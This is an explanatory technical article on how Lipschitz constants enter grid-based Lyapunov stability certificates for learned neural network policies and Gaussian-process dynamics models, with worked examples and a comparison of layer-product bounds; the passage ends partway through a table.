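# Lipschitz constants in Lyapunov certificates for neural network policies and learned dynamics

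## Background: Lyapunov functions, Lipschitz constants and learned controllers

A Lyapunov certificate is a proof that a controlled system returns to its goal from every state in a stated set. It uses a function of the state that, like height above a valley floor, is zero at the goal and positive everywhere else. If this function decreases at every time step, the system must end at the goal. Aleksandr Lyapunov developed the method in the 1890s for differential equations. Control engineers now also apply it to learned controllers, often neural networks, whose formulas are too long to analyse by hand. A Lipschitz constant, named after the German mathematician Rudolf Lipschitz, is a limit on how fast a function can change. A computer can use this limit when checking that the Lyapunov function decreases.

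### The controlled system

At each discrete time step t, the system has a state x_t, which is a list of n numbers, and the controller applies an action u_t. The dynamics f then give the next state, x_{t+1} = f(x_t, u_t). A policy π chooses the action from the state, u_t = π(x_t). Substituting the policy into the dynamics gives the closed loop, x_{t+1} = f(x_t, π(x_t)), in which the next state depends only on the current state. By convention the goal is the origin, x = 0, and the closed loop must stay there once it arrives.

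A common test case is the inverted pendulum, a rod balanced above its pivot. The state consists of the rod's angle and angular velocity, and the action is a torque. In *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees*, Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues (2017) train a neural network policy for a simulated pendulum whose motor is too weak to stop the rod falling once it leans past a certain angle. No policy can return the rod to upright from every state, so a certificate has to specify the states from which the policy does.

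A one-dimensional example illustrates most of the ideas. Let x⁺ = 1.5x + u, where x⁺ is the next state. Without control, the state grows by half at every step. With the policy π(x) = −x, the system becomes x⁺ = 0.5x, and the state halves at every step.

### The decrease condition

A Lyapunov function v gives each state a number that is zero at the goal and positive elsewhere, and it is meant to fall at every step. The requirement that it does fall is the decrease condition:

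v(f(x, π(x))) < v(x).

Until someone has shown this, v is only a candidate. A level set V(c) contains all states where v(x) is at most c. A region of attraction is a set of states such that if the system starts in the set, it stays there and converges to the goal. Every certificate relies on the theorem that if the decrease condition holds at every state of a level set except the goal, that level set is a region of attraction.

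For the system x⁺ = 0.5x and the function v(x) = x², the next value of v is 0.25x², a quarter of its current value. Starting from x = 2, the values of v are 4, 1, 0.25, 0.0625 and so on. Since v decreases at every state except zero, every level set v(x) ≤ c is a region of attraction. With an added cubic term, x⁺ = 0.5x + 0.5x³, v decreases only where 0 < |x| < 1. The state x = 1 maps to itself and states with |x| > 1 move away from zero, so the level sets with c < 1 are regions of attraction and larger ones are not.

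*Lyapunov Theory for Discrete Time Systems* (Bof, Carli and Schenato, 2018) proves that if v falls at every step away from the goal, the state converges to the goal. Suppose the state starts in a closed and bounded level set V(c). Since v falls, the next state also has v below c, so the system stays inside. The successive values of v decrease and can't go below zero, so they approach some limit ℓ ≥ 0. If ℓ were positive, all the states visited would lie where v is between ℓ and c, a closed and bounded region that excludes the goal. The loss of v in one step is continuous and positive on that region, so it has a smallest value γ > 0 there. Losing at least γ each time, v would drop below ℓ after finitely many steps, which contradicts the choice of ℓ. So ℓ = 0, and because v is continuous and is zero only at the goal, the state converges to the goal.

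Without the strict inequality, the state may not converge to the goal. For example, if x⁺ = −x and v = x², v never rises, but a nonzero state flips between two values forever. Bof and colleagues show that a v that never rises still guarantees a weaker form of stability, in which trajectories that start near the goal stay near it.

In discrete time, unlike in continuous time, a state can jump out of the domain on which v was examined, and a lower v at the next state is then no use. Berkenkamp and colleagues rule this out by assuming that f maps the state space into itself. Proofs that use verification software often need an additional check. *α,β-CROWN*, a program that bounds the outputs of neural networks, accepts only boxes as input, so the tutorial *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) works with the part of a level set that lies in a chosen box. The proof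 must then also show that the next state stays in the box.

For a linear closed loop x⁺ = Ax, algebra can show that a Lyapunov function decreases at every nonzero state. Let v(x) = xᵀPx, where P is symmetric and positive definite (xᵀPx > 0 for every nonzero x). In one step v changes by −xᵀQx, with Q = P − AᵀPA, so v falls at every nonzero state exactly when Q is also positive definite. A suitable P exists exactly when every eigenvalue of A has absolute value below 1. For example, A = 0.5 and P = 1 give Q = 0.75. If the linear part of a smooth nonlinear system at the goal passes this eigenvalue test, the same quadratic function also works for the nonlinear system, but the decrease is guaranteed only in some neighbourhood of the goal, which may be tiny.

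Far from the goal, the choice of v determines how large a region can be certified. Energy is a natural candidate for mechanical systems. Berkenkamp and colleagues use the expected future cost of running the policy, which reinforcement learning already computes. A quadratic v has ellipsoids as level sets, and the largest region of attraction is seldom an ellipsoid, so a quadratic certificate can miss much of it. For this reason Richards, Berkenkamp and Krause (2018), in *The Lyapunov Neural Network*, set v(x) = φ(x)ᵀφ(x), where φ is a neural network whose layers map only the zero input to zero, so v is positive everywhere except at the goal, regardless of training. *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (2026) trains the policy and Lyapunov function together and also builds positivity into the network. The decrease condition still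 needs checking, because it depends on the dynamics and the policy as well as on v.

### Lipschitz constants

To say how far apart two states are, one needs a norm. The 1-norm ‖x‖₁ adds up the absolute values of the entries, and the 2-norm ‖x‖₂ is ordinary Euclidean length. For the vector (3, −4) they are 7 and 5. A function g has Lipschitz constant L on a set if

‖g(x) − g(y)‖ ≤ L‖x − y‖

for every pair x, y in the set, with the same norm on both sides unless the text states otherwise. If L works, so does any larger number. Some authors, among them Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, keep the name for the least such number, the smallest Lipschitz constant. A certificate can use any valid L. An L that is too large makes the check harder to pass, while a number below the smallest constant invalidates the proof.

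Gouk, Frank and colleagues (2018), in *Regularisation of Neural Networks by Enforcing Lipschitz Continuity*, derive the smallest Lipschitz constant of the function x ↦ Wx, where W is a matrix, in several norms. In the 1-norm it is the largest absolute column sum, and in the 2-norm it is the largest singular value, which is the greatest factor by which W stretches a vector's length. For example, the matrix with rows (1, 1) and (1, −1) has constant 2 in the 1-norm and √2, about 1.41, in the 2-norm. Constants from different norms need to be converted to the same norm before they are combined. If a function with m outputs has constant L in the 2-norm, then √m·L is a valid constant in the 1-norm, and for the matrix above it equals the smallest one. For a function with a single output, such as v, the factor √m is 1, so L is also valid in the 1-norm.

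Lipschitz constants can also be found from derivatives. For a differentiable function with one output, the smallest Lipschitz constant in the 2-norm on a convex set (one that contains the straight segment between any two of its points) is the least upper bound of the gradient's length on that set. For a function with several outputs, the same result holds with the norm of the Jacobian, the matrix of partial derivatives, in place of the gradient's length.

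A global Lipschitz constant holds on the whole space, while a local constant holds only in a stated region. For example, v(x) = x² has no global constant on the real line, because |x² − y²| = |x + y|·|x − y| and the factor |x + y| can be arbitrarily large. It does have the local constant 2 on the interval from −1 to 1, and 0.2 on the interval from −0.1 to 0.1. Jordan and Dimakis (2020), in *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU networks*, define the smallest local constant as the least upper bound on the slope over all pairs of points in the region. The older phrase "locally Lipschitz" means something weaker, that each point has some neighbourhood on which some constant holds. Bof and colleagues note that such a function still has a single constant on every closed and bounded set, which is enough for a certificate on a bounded level set.

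### Composition, and neural networks as compositions

Suppose f has constant L_f and g has constant L_g. Then

‖g(f(x)) − g(f(y))‖ ≤ L_g‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ L_g·L_f‖x − y‖,

so the composition g(f(x)) has constant L_g·L_f. Constants multiply under composition, provided the norm on f's output is the norm on g's input. For a sum or difference of two functions, they add. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, a review of the field, prove both rules in any p-norm, the family to which the 1-norm and the 2-norm belong.

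The product is valid but, as Gouk and colleagues point out, it need not be the smallest constant of the composition even when each factor is the smallest for its own function. In the controlled example, the closed loop first maps x to the pair (x, −x), which has 1-norm constant 2, and then applies 1.5x + u, which has constant 1.5. The product is 3, but the closed loop is x⁺ = 0.5x, with constant 0.5, so the product is six times too large. In the 2-norm, the product is about 2.55. The policy works by counteracting the dynamics, but a product of separate constants doesn't capture the direction of either effect. It is therefore the same for this good controller, u = −x, as for its opposite, u = +x.

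A feed-forward neural network is itself a long composition. It alternates matrices with activation functions, simple nonlinear functions that act on each entry separately. With two hidden layers the policy reads

z₁ = ρ(W₁x + b₁), z₂ = ρ(W₂z₁ + b₂), π(x) = W₃z₂ + b₃,

where training sets the weight matrices W and the offset vectors b. The usual activation is the ReLU, ρ(z) = max(0, z), which keeps positive entries and replaces negative ones by zero. Berkenkamp and colleagues use a network of this kind for the pendulum, with 32 neurons in each hidden layer, so W₂ alone has 1,024 entries.

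A layer's Lipschitz constant is the norm of its matrix, because the offset cancels in the difference between two outputs. The ReLU has constant 1 in both norms, because its slope between any two points lies between 0 and 1. By the composition rule, every feed-forward ReLU network has a finite global constant. By contrast, Luo and colleagues report that standard dot-product self-attention, the central operation of transformer models, generally has no global constant, since its bound grows with the size of the input.

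### When the dynamics are unknown

So far f has been a known formula. For a real machine, an engineer often has an approximate model and some noisy measurements. A Gaussian process, which is a probability distribution over functions, can combine them. Once fitted to the data, it gives a mean μ and a standard deviation σ at any state and action. The mean is the best prediction, and the standard deviation measures the uncertainty in it.

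A kernel k(z, z′) specifies how strongly the function's values at two inputs z and z′ go together. A common choice, the squared-exponential kernel, makes this fall off smoothly with distance. With n measurements y and noise variance s², and a prior mean of zero, the formulas are

μ(z) = k(z)ᵀ(K + s²I)⁻¹y, σ²(z) = k(z, z) − k(z)ᵀ(K + s²I)⁻¹k(z).

Here k(z) is the vector of kernel values between z and the measured inputs, K is the matrix of kernel values between pairs of measured inputs, and I is the identity matrix. If an approximate model is available, y contains the measured deviations from it, and the prediction is the model's output plus μ.

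With one measurement y, the kernel exp(−d²/2) for inputs at distance d, and noise variance s² = 0.01, the mean at the measured input is 0.99y and the standard deviation is about 0.1. Three units away, the mean and standard deviation are almost back to 0 and 1, their values before any data. For a state with several components, the usual practice is to fit one Gaussian process to each component. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Control under Time-Varying Dynamics* (2026) does this with state and action together as the input, and *Incremental Input-to-State Stabilization of Partially Unknown Control-Affine Systems within Prescribed Safe Sets* (2026) does it for an unknown function of the state alone.

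A standard deviation alone does not bound the prediction error, so Berkenkamp and colleagues assume a bound. They assume that for some factor β, with probability at least 1 − δ, the error ‖f(x, u) − μ(x, u)‖₁ is at most β·σ(x, u) simultaneously for all states, actions and numbers of measurements. Here μ is the full prediction of the next state and σ is the sum of the uncertainties of its components. If the assumption is true, a certificate built on it holds with probability at least 1 − δ.

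### Finitely many checks

Given the dynamics, the policy and v, a computer can evaluate both sides of the decrease condition at any state. But a level set contains infinitely many states, and Berkenkamp and colleagues say that checking the continuous domain directly is intractable without further restrictive assumptions about the model.

A fine grid is not enough by itself either. In the earlier example, x⁺ = 1.5x + u with v = x², we can add a narrow spike to the policy −x. The spike is zero up to x = 0.504, rises linearly to 0.2525 at x = 0.505, and falls linearly back to zero at x = 0.506. Three ReLU neurons can produce it. If we test every multiple of 0.01 between −1 and 1, we miss the spike and see v fall by three quarters at every point except the goal. But the state 0.505 maps to 0.2525 + 0.2525 = 0.505, so a system that starts there never moves.

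To do this, the closed loop had to climb from 0.25 at the grid point 0.50 to 0.505 at a point 0.005 away, an average slope of 51. A known Lipschitz constant below 51 for the closed loop would have ruled out that failure without testing the state 0.505. Berkenkamp and colleagues extend this to a theorem about grids, which requires a stricter decrease at each grid point. Since a computer can check only finitely many states, what justifies a claim about all of them, and how large must the decrease at the checked states be?

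## The grid check and the margin it demands

To cover the states between grid points, the check has to demand more at the grid points than the decrease condition does. Write Δv(x) = v(f(x, π(x))) − v(x) for the change in v over one step, so that the decrease condition reads Δv(x) < 0. Suppose Δv has a Lipschitz constant L_Δv, and every state lies within a distance τ of some grid point. Then Δv at any state is at most L_Δv·τ higher than at the nearest grid point. A grid point at which

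Δv(x) < −L_Δv·τ

therefore proves the decrease condition for every state within τ of it. The distance τ is the covering radius of the grid, and the product L_Δv·τ is the margin that v has to clear at each grid point. Berkenkamp and colleagues prove a version of this for learned dynamics, as Theorem 2 of their paper, with all distances in the 1-norm.

### The combined constant

Engineers rarely have a Lipschitz constant for Δv itself, so Berkenkamp and colleagues build one from the constants L_v for the Lyapunov function, L_f for the dynamics and L_π for the policy. We can derive it by following the distance between two states x and y through one step.

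The policy's actions at x and y differ by at most L_π‖x − y‖₁. The dynamics receive the state together with the action, and the 1-norm of such a pair is the sum of the 1-norms of its parts. The two inputs to f are therefore at most (L_π + 1)‖x − y‖₁ apart, where the 1 accounts for the state. After f, the two next states are at most L_f(L_π + 1)‖x − y‖₁ apart, and the values of v there differ by at most L_v times that. Finally, Δv subtracts v at the current state, which can itself differ by L_v‖x − y‖₁. Constants add under subtraction, so

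L_Δv = L_v·L_f·(L_π + 1) + L_v.

The spiked policy from the previous section shows how the combined constant sets the margin. The dynamics are 1.5x + u, with L_f = 1.5, and v = x², with L_v = 2 between −1 and 1. The grid has a point at every multiple of 0.01, so τ = 0.005. The plain policy −x has L_π = 1, which gives a combined constant of 8 and a margin of 8τ = 0.04. Since v falls by 0.75x², every grid point with |x| of 0.24 or more passes. The spike raises L_π to 253.5 and the margin to about 3.8. On this interval v never exceeds 1, so it cannot fall by 3.8, and every grid point fails. The large constant therefore blocks the false certificate, even though the check never evaluates the policy at 0.505, where the system gets stuck.

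### Adding the uncertainty of a learned model

If f is unknown, so is v(f(x, u)), and the check needs an upper bound on it. Under the assumed error bound β·σ(x, u) on the Gaussian process's prediction μ(x, u), v at the true next state lies in the interval

v(μ(x, u)) ± L_v·β·σ(x, u).

Every new measurement gives a new interval, and Berkenkamp and colleagues intersect it with all the earlier ones. They may do so because the assumption covers all numbers of measurements at once. The upper end of the intersection after n measurements, u_n(x, u), can therefore only fall or stay the same as data come in. Theorem 2 puts it in the place of the unknown value. If

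u_n(x, π(x)) < v(x) − L_Δv·τ

at every grid point of the level set V(c), then with probability at least 1 − δ the decrease condition holds throughout V(c), and V(c) is a region of attraction.

The proof bounds the difference between the predicted change in v at a grid point and the true change at a nearby state by splitting it into three parts. The first is the gap between v at the predicted and true next states of the grid point, which is at most L_v·β·σ. The second is the gap between v at the true next states of the grid point and the nearby state, which is at most L_v·L_f·(L_π + 1)·τ. The third is the gap between v at the two current states, which is at most L_v·τ. The proof needs to bound model error only at the grid points, because the Lipschitz constants extend the result to nearby states. More data shrinks only the first part, so reducing the other two requires a finer grid or smaller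 constants.

The theorem needs a small correction at the edge of the level set. It requires tests only at grid points in V(c), but the nearest grid point to a state just inside V(c) can lie just outside. A level set small enough to contain no grid point would pass without any test. One fix is to test every grid point within τ of V(c). Another is to certify only the slightly smaller level set V(c − L_v·τ), because the nearest grid point to any state in that set lies in V(c).

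### Which actions the learner may try

To shrink σ, a learner has to take measurements by applying actions to the real system. Inside a certified level set the policy's own action is safe, but the learner also needs data on other actions. An untried action is acceptable if the next state certainly lies in V(c), since the policy can bring the system back from there. The condition is u_n(x, u) ≤ c, which is weaker than the decrease condition because v may rise for a step as long as it stays at or below c.

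In their theoretical algorithm, Berkenkamp and colleagues use Lipschitz constants to extend this permission from one state-action pair to its neighbours. If the learner may try the pair z, then it may also try a pair z′ in V(c) for which

u_n(z) + L_v·L_f·‖z − z′‖₁ ≤ c.

The policy's Lipschitz constant does not appear here, because the learner chooses the action freely. With L_v = 2 and L_f = 1.1, if a state-action pair's upper bound is 0.22 below c, the learner may also use any pair within a combined state-action distance of 0.1. Doubling L_f would halve that distance. The same algorithm extends the decrease test from pair to pair in a similar way, but uses the larger constant L_Δv instead of L_v·L_f.

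Among the permitted pairs, the learner measures the one with the widest interval for v at the next state. Berkenkamp and colleagues prove that after finitely many measurements it has explored at least as much as an idealized learner that knows v(f(x, u)) to within a chosen accuracy everywhere in the safe set. But the idealized learner generalizes with the same Lipschitz constants, so loose constants limit how much exploration the theorem guarantees.

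Their practical algorithm skips the Lipschitz step and computes u_n at each candidate action directly from the Gaussian process, whose kernel already correlates the values at nearby inputs. It also tries only actions close to the current policy's, because distant ones are unlikely to enlarge the region. They say this version keeps the safety guarantee but loses the exploration guarantee.

### What the policy's constant costs in grid points

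The margin is the product of the combined constant and τ, so a larger constant requires a finer grid. Suppose the state space is the square from −1 to 1 in both directions, L_v = 2, L_f = 1.1, and v falls by slightly more than 0.05 at every state to be certified. The margin can then be at most 0.05, so τ can be at most 0.05 divided by the combined constant.

Suppose one method gives the bound L_π = 10 for a neural network policy and a more careful method gives 4. The combined constant is 2 × 1.1 × 11 + 2 = 26.2 with the first bound and 2 × 1.1 × 5 + 2 = 13 with the second. If each grid point is at the centre of a square cell, the farthest states in the cell are its corners. Each corner is half a side away along each axis, so τ, the distance in the 1-norm, equals the side length. The grid then needs about 1,048 cells along each axis, or 1.1 million in all, with the bound of 10, and 520 along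 each axis, or about 270,000 in all, with the bound of 4.

In d dimensions, the corner of a cell is d half-sides away from its center, and the number of cells is (d·L_Δv/0.05)^d. The ratio between the two bounds grows from about 4 in two dimensions to about 67 in six.

| Bound on the policy, L_π | Combined constant | Grid points, two dimensions | Grid points, six dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26.2 | 1.1 million | 9.7 × 10²⁰ |
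| 4 | 13 | 270,000 | 1.4 × 10¹⁹ |
| 0 | 4.2 | 28,000 | 1.6 × 10¹⁶ |

The last row is for a policy that applies the same action everywhere. No bound on a network can do better than this, and the combined constant is still L_v·(L_f + 1) = 4.2. A better bound on the policy can therefore make a slow two-dimensional check quick, but in six dimensions it saves a factor of 67 and the grid is still too large for any computer to check. Berkenkamp and colleagues acknowledge this curse of dimensionality, but point out that the check need not run in real time, because a policy that has already passed remains safe to use while the computer checks the next one.

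### A loss that no better network bound removes

The formula for L_Δv adds two constants as if v at the next state and v at the current state always changed in opposite directions as x varies. For a good controller they mostly change together. For example, in the closed loop x⁺ = 0.9x with v(x) = |x|, v changes by −0.1|x| in one step, so the smallest Lipschitz constant of Δv is 0.1. The formula gives 0.9 + 1 = 1.9, even though the closed-loop constant of 0.9 and L_v = 1 are both exact. With a constant of 1.9, a grid point passes only if 0.1|x| > 1.9τ, so every grid point within 19τ of the goal fails. With a constant of 0.1, every grid point farther than τ from the goal would pass.

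For x⁺ = ax with a between 0 and 1, the smallest valid constant is 1 − a, but the formula gives 1 + a. The overestimate is worst when the state changes little in one step, as happens with short time steps. At a = 0.99, grid points within 199τ of the goal fail the check. The simulated pendulum of Richards and colleagues advances by 0.01 seconds at a time, so its state hardly moves and v hardly falls in each step. A shorter step makes the decrease even smaller, but the combined constant never drops below roughly 2L_v, because the closed loop approaches the identity map.

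The closed-loop constant is also loose for two other reasons. It doesn't account for the cancellation between policy and dynamics described in the previous section, and it uses a single L_f for both the state and the action. A one-dimensional example in *safe learning*, the code that Berkenkamp, Turchetta, Schoellig and Krause released with the 2017 paper, uses x⁺ = x + 0.1u as its approximate model. The slope is 1 in the state and 0.1 in the action, so a single L_f covering both must be 1. For a policy with L_π = 10, the formula bounds the closed loop by 1 × 11 = 11. Treating the two inputs separately gives 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 2.

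Both of these losses can be avoided without changing the check. According to the documentation page *safe_learning.Lyapunov*, the program takes one Lipschitz constant for the closed loop, including the policy, so a user may supply any valid constant, however it was obtained. The example x⁺ = 0.9x shows the loss that remains even when that constant is exact. Only a bound on Δv as a whole can account for v at the next state and v at the current state rising and falling together.

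### The neighbourhood of the goal

At the goal Δv is zero, because the system stays there. Close to the goal Δv is close to zero, while the margin is a fixed positive number, so some neighbourhood of the goal fails for every grid and every policy. One can say how large this neighbourhood is at least. Since v is never negative, it cannot fall by more than its current value, and a grid point can pass only if v(x) > L_Δv·τ. Since v(x) is at most L_v‖x‖₁, passing also requires

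‖x‖₁ > (L_f·(L_π + 1) + 1)·τ.

With L_f = 1.1, the excluded radius is at least 13.1τ for a policy bound of 10 and 6.5τ for a bound of 4, even for a controller that could reach the goal in a single step. Slower controllers have a larger excluded radius. For x⁺ = 0.9x, the corresponding minimum is 1.9τ, but the actual radius is ten times larger because v falls by only a tenth of its value per step.

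Rescaling v does not help, because L_v cancels out of the last formula. Multiplying v by 100 makes the decrease at each state 100 times larger, but it also makes L_v and the margin 100 times larger, so the same grid points pass. For x⁺ = 0.9x and v = 100|x|, the decrease is 10|x| and the combined constant is 190, so the excluded radius is still 19τ.

The shape of v affects which grid points pass. With v = x² on the interval from −1 to 1, L_v is 2, the combined constant is 3.8 and the decrease is 0.19x², so a grid point passes only if x² > 20τ. At τ = 0.001, all grid points within 0.14 of the goal fail, compared with 0.019 for v = |x|. The square is flat near zero, so its decrease there is tiny, but a global L_v sets the margin everywhere based on the steep slope at the ends of the interval.

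A grid that becomes finer towards the goal shrinks the hole with far fewer points than a uniform one. In the example with v = |x|, a check at grid point x can cover all states within |x|/19 of it. About 66 points are then enough to certify the states from 1 down to 0.001, while a uniform grid needs about 9,000. Berkenkamp and colleagues suggest such an adaptive grid as the way to handle larger systems, and their code offers it as an option. But each point covers a smaller stretch than the one before, and no finite number of them reaches the goal.

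With the hole left open, the check can still prove that the system stays near the goal, but not that it converges. Wherever the check succeeds, v keeps falling until the state enters the hole. Since the goal maps to itself, a state at distance r from it can move to a distance of at most L_f·(L_π + 1)·r in one step. If all states within that distance lie in the level set, the system can leave the hole but never the level set, and v starts falling again outside the hole. Proving convergence takes a separate argument near the goal, such as the eigenvalue test on the linear part of the dynamics, and the neighbourhood where that argument holds must cover the hole.

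Berkenkamp and colleagues assume that their initial policy is stable on some small set around the goal. They exempt that set from the test by also assuming, before any data arrive, that its state-action pairs satisfy the margin. This second assumption is false at the goal itself, because v cannot fall below zero. Convergence near the goal therefore depends on what the engineer knows about the initial policy rather than on the grid check.

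In the theory, the exemption covers only the initial policy's actions, so a retrained network that acts differently near the goal would need its own argument. In the code, the user passes a list of states "known to be safe a priori", without actions, and the option to re-verify states skips this list. Someone who retrains the policy must therefore show separately that it is still stable at those states. The list can be large. In a one-dimensional demonstration in *safe learning*, on the interval from −1 to 1, no state is certified with the untrained model, and the notebook assumes that every state with |x| < 0.2 is safe.

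### The 2017 pendulum experiment

Berkenkamp and colleagues tried the method on the simulated pendulum with the weak motor. In the code, full torque is just enough to hold the rod at a lean of 30 degrees. The learner's approximate model was a linearized, frictionless pendulum with two thirds of the true mass. The best policy for that model applies too little torque and stabilizes the true pendulum only in a small region, which served as the initial safe set. A Gaussian process then learned the difference between the model and the true pendulum, and the ReLU network described earlier replaced the initial policy.

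They stored v, the policy's expected future cost, as a piecewise linear function on a triangulated state space. A graph search can quickly confirm that such a function has the properties v needs for the theorem to apply. The experiment's notebook uses a grid of 2,001 by 1,501 points, about 3 million in all, over the scaled angle and velocity. The spacing is 0.002 in both directions, and the notebook sets τ to 0.002, the correct covering radius in the 1-norm.

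The margin also influenced training, because the cost that the network minimizes includes the term u_n − v + L_Δv·τ at each grid point. This term is negative where the test succeeds, and because L_Δv contains L_π, it favors policies with a small Lipschitz constant. If the optimization fails and shrinks the certified region, the learner can return to the previous policy, whose certificate remains valid.

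After 50 measurements, the certified region had grown well beyond the initial one and lay inside the true region of attraction. The pendulum never fell during learning, and the final policy controlled it much better than the initial one. The paper plots the regions but does not give their areas, so readers cannot tell how much of the true region was left uncertified because of the Lipschitz constants.

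For L_π, the experiment uses a layer-product bound, which multiplies the norms of the network's weight matrices. This bound is never smaller than the true constant, so it preserves the guarantee but requires a wider margin. For v, the experiment uses local constants instead of a global one. The guarantee still holds if each local constant is valid both around the grid point and around its next state, where the formula uses L_v a second time. Local constants reportedly sped up exploration greatly, and the example with v = x² suggests why. At τ = 0.001, they reduce the excluded radius from 0.14 to about 0.02, because x² is nearly flat near the goal and its local constant there is small.

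The third choice, fixing β at 2, weakens the guarantee. The theory prescribes a β that grows with the amount of data, which the authors consider conservative. They write that with β = 2 the decrease holds with high probability at each state separately, "rather than jointly over the state space". A region of attraction requires the decrease to hold jointly, because one bad state can trap the system. If the Gaussian process describes the pendulum correctly, an error of more than two standard deviations at a given point has a probability of about 5 percent. If one adds up the probabilities of failure at 3 million grid points, being 95 percent sure of all of them together takes a β between five and six. Errors at neighbouring points are strongly correlated, so this sum overestimates the β required, but the experiment does not show that 2 is enough. The single run without a fall is consistent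 with the guarantee but is too little evidence to test a probability.

L_f needs the same scrutiny, because the program accepts any number the user supplies. In the one-dimensional demonstration, the closed loop is 0.25x plus an unknown function, and the notebook sets the closed loop's Lipschitz constant to 0.25. A formula that adds a term for the unknown function appears beside this value, but only in a comment. With the lower value, the margin may be too small, and the theorem no longer applies. Valid values of L_f for unknown dynamics require assumptions about the kernel, which a later section discusses.

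### The same test with a neural Lyapunov function

In the 2017 experiment, the network was the policy. Richards and colleagues instead apply the test to a fixed linear policy, whose output stops at the torque limit, and a neural Lyapunov function φ(x)ᵀφ(x), where φ has three layers of 64 tanh units. The policy's Lipschitz constant is now easy to bound, since it is at most the norm of one small matrix, but L_v is harder. On a level set V(c), the length of φ(x) is at most √c, so 2√c times a Lipschitz constant of φ is a valid L_v there. Overestimating φ's constant widens the margin in proportion. Rescaling the Lyapunov function does not help here either, and Richards and colleagues use the freedom to choose its scale to fix the target level at c = 1.

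Training alternates with checking. The program tests Δv(x) < −L_Δv·τ at the grid points in order of increasing v to find the largest level set that passes. It then samples states from a somewhat larger level set and simulates them forward. It labels those that end up in the certified set "safe", since the system converges from there and they must therefore belong to the region of attraction. Next, it updates the network's parameters so that the next level set includes the safe states and excludes the others, with a penalty wherever v fails to decrease at a safe state. The penalty discourages such failures but doesn't rule them out, so the program repeats the grid test after every update.

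After 18 rounds of 10 training steps each, the certified level set covered most of the true region, which Richards and colleagues estimated by simulating a grid of starting states. It covered more of that region than the level sets of two standard alternatives: the quadratic v for the linearized pendulum and a sixth-degree polynomial from semidefinite programming. The polynomial did poorly because that method could not represent the torque limit. All three candidates were tested with the same policy and pendulum, so the gain comes from the shape of v. However, the certified level rose and fell during training, and Richards and colleagues say that the certified set need not approach the true region in general.

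They also report that, during training, the decrease condition tended to fail near the goal, where both v and Δv flatten out. They therefore gave the penalty a weight of 1,000 and divided it by v(x), so that states near the goal count for more. This can repair a network for which v actually rises near the goal, but the grid test will still fail there because points that close to the goal cannot clear the margin. A scan in order of increasing v starts with those points, so it has to skip a neighbourhood of the goal, and the certificate has to cover that neighbourhood by other means.

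## Multiplying layer norms, and cheap improvements on it

The layer-product bound, which the 2017 pendulum experiment used for its policy, comes from work on image recognition. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) found that changes too small to see could make a classifier mislabel an image. To bound how much a network can amplify a small change, they multiplied the Lipschitz constants of its layers.

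Since a ReLU layer's constant is at most the norm of its weight matrix, a network with n weight matrices has the constant

‖W₁‖·‖W₂‖·…·‖W_n‖.

In the 1-norm, computing each factor takes only a few additions. In the 2-norm, each factor is a largest singular value, which programs usually find with the power method, repeatedly multiplying a vector by WᵀW and rescaling it to length 1. The estimate approaches the true value from below, so a certificate in the 2-norm needs a small allowance for the remaining error.

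Szegedy and colleagues report layer bounds between 2.75 and 11 for AlexNet, an image classifier with eight layers, but the product of these bounds is about 790,000. They point out that a small bound proves that a network is stable, but a large one doesn't prove instability. The bound is still used, for example in *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026), which rescales each weight matrix during training to keep the product below a chosen limit.

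An easy way to tighten the bound for some activations is to use their smallest Lipschitz constant. Scaman and Virmaux use a constant of 1 for the sigmoid, an S-shaped activation with values between 0 and 1, but Luo and colleagues prove that its smallest constant is 1/4. In a network with three hidden sigmoid layers, this correction makes the bound 64 times smaller. It doesn't change the bound for ReLU networks, because ReLU's smallest constant is 1.

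### Why the product is too large

At a given input, each ReLU neuron is either active, with slope 1, or inactive, with slope 0. If D₁ is the diagonal matrix of these slopes in the first hidden layer, D₂ the one in the second, and so on, then the network's Jacobian is

W_n·D_{n−1}·W_{n−1}·…·D₁·W₁.

The layer product replaces the norm of this matrix product by a product of norms, with each ‖D‖ set to 1. Scaman and Virmaux show that, in the 2-norm, the result is exact only if the change that one layer stretches most leaves the activation in the direction that the next layer stretches most. A diagonal matrix of zeros and ones can do little to turn one direction into another, so in practice the directions don't line up. *On Lipschitz Bounds of General Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) attributes the gap between computed and observed constants to this misalignment and to the ReLU and pooling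 layers, which shrink distances.

The product bound also does not use the fact that ReLU slopes are never negative. Syed and Hu (2025) note in *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* that the bound holds for any activation with Lipschitz constant 1, including the absolute value, whose slope can be −1. Suppose a network computes ρ(3x + b₁) − ρ(2x + b₂). With ReLU, its slope is 3, −2, 1 or 0, so 3 is a valid constant. With the absolute value, the slope could reach 3 + 2 = 5, which equals the layer product in the 1-norm. Control theorists call an activation slope-restricted if its slopes lie in a known interval, which for ReLU is 0 to 1.

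Inactive neurons can make the bound's error arbitrarily large. Kuang, Xu and colleagues (2026) give the example y = ReLU(1000x), z = ReLU(−1000y) in *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias*. The product of the layer norms is a million, but y is never negative, so z is always zero and the smallest Lipschitz constant is 0.

### How the error grows with depth

Multiplying the layer norms also multiplies their errors. Scaman and Virmaux estimate the effect for wide layers in which one direction dominates and the dominant directions of neighbouring layers are random. Each activation layer then makes the product too large by a factor of about π. Five weight matrices have four activation layers between them, so the product is about π⁴ ≈ 97 times too large.

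They also measured the error on ReLU networks with 20 neurons per layer, trained on data from a random smooth function of two variables. With only two inputs, they could search a fine grid for the steepest slope, which very closely approximates the smallest Lipschitz constant.

| Layers | Layer product | SeqLip | Grid search | Layer product ÷ grid search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 33.0 | 21.5 | 6.6 | 5 |
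| 5 | 134 | 72.9 | 7.1 | 19 |
| 7 | 295 | 130 | 6.5 | 45 |
| 10 | 19,248 | 2,463 | 17.1 | 1,126 |

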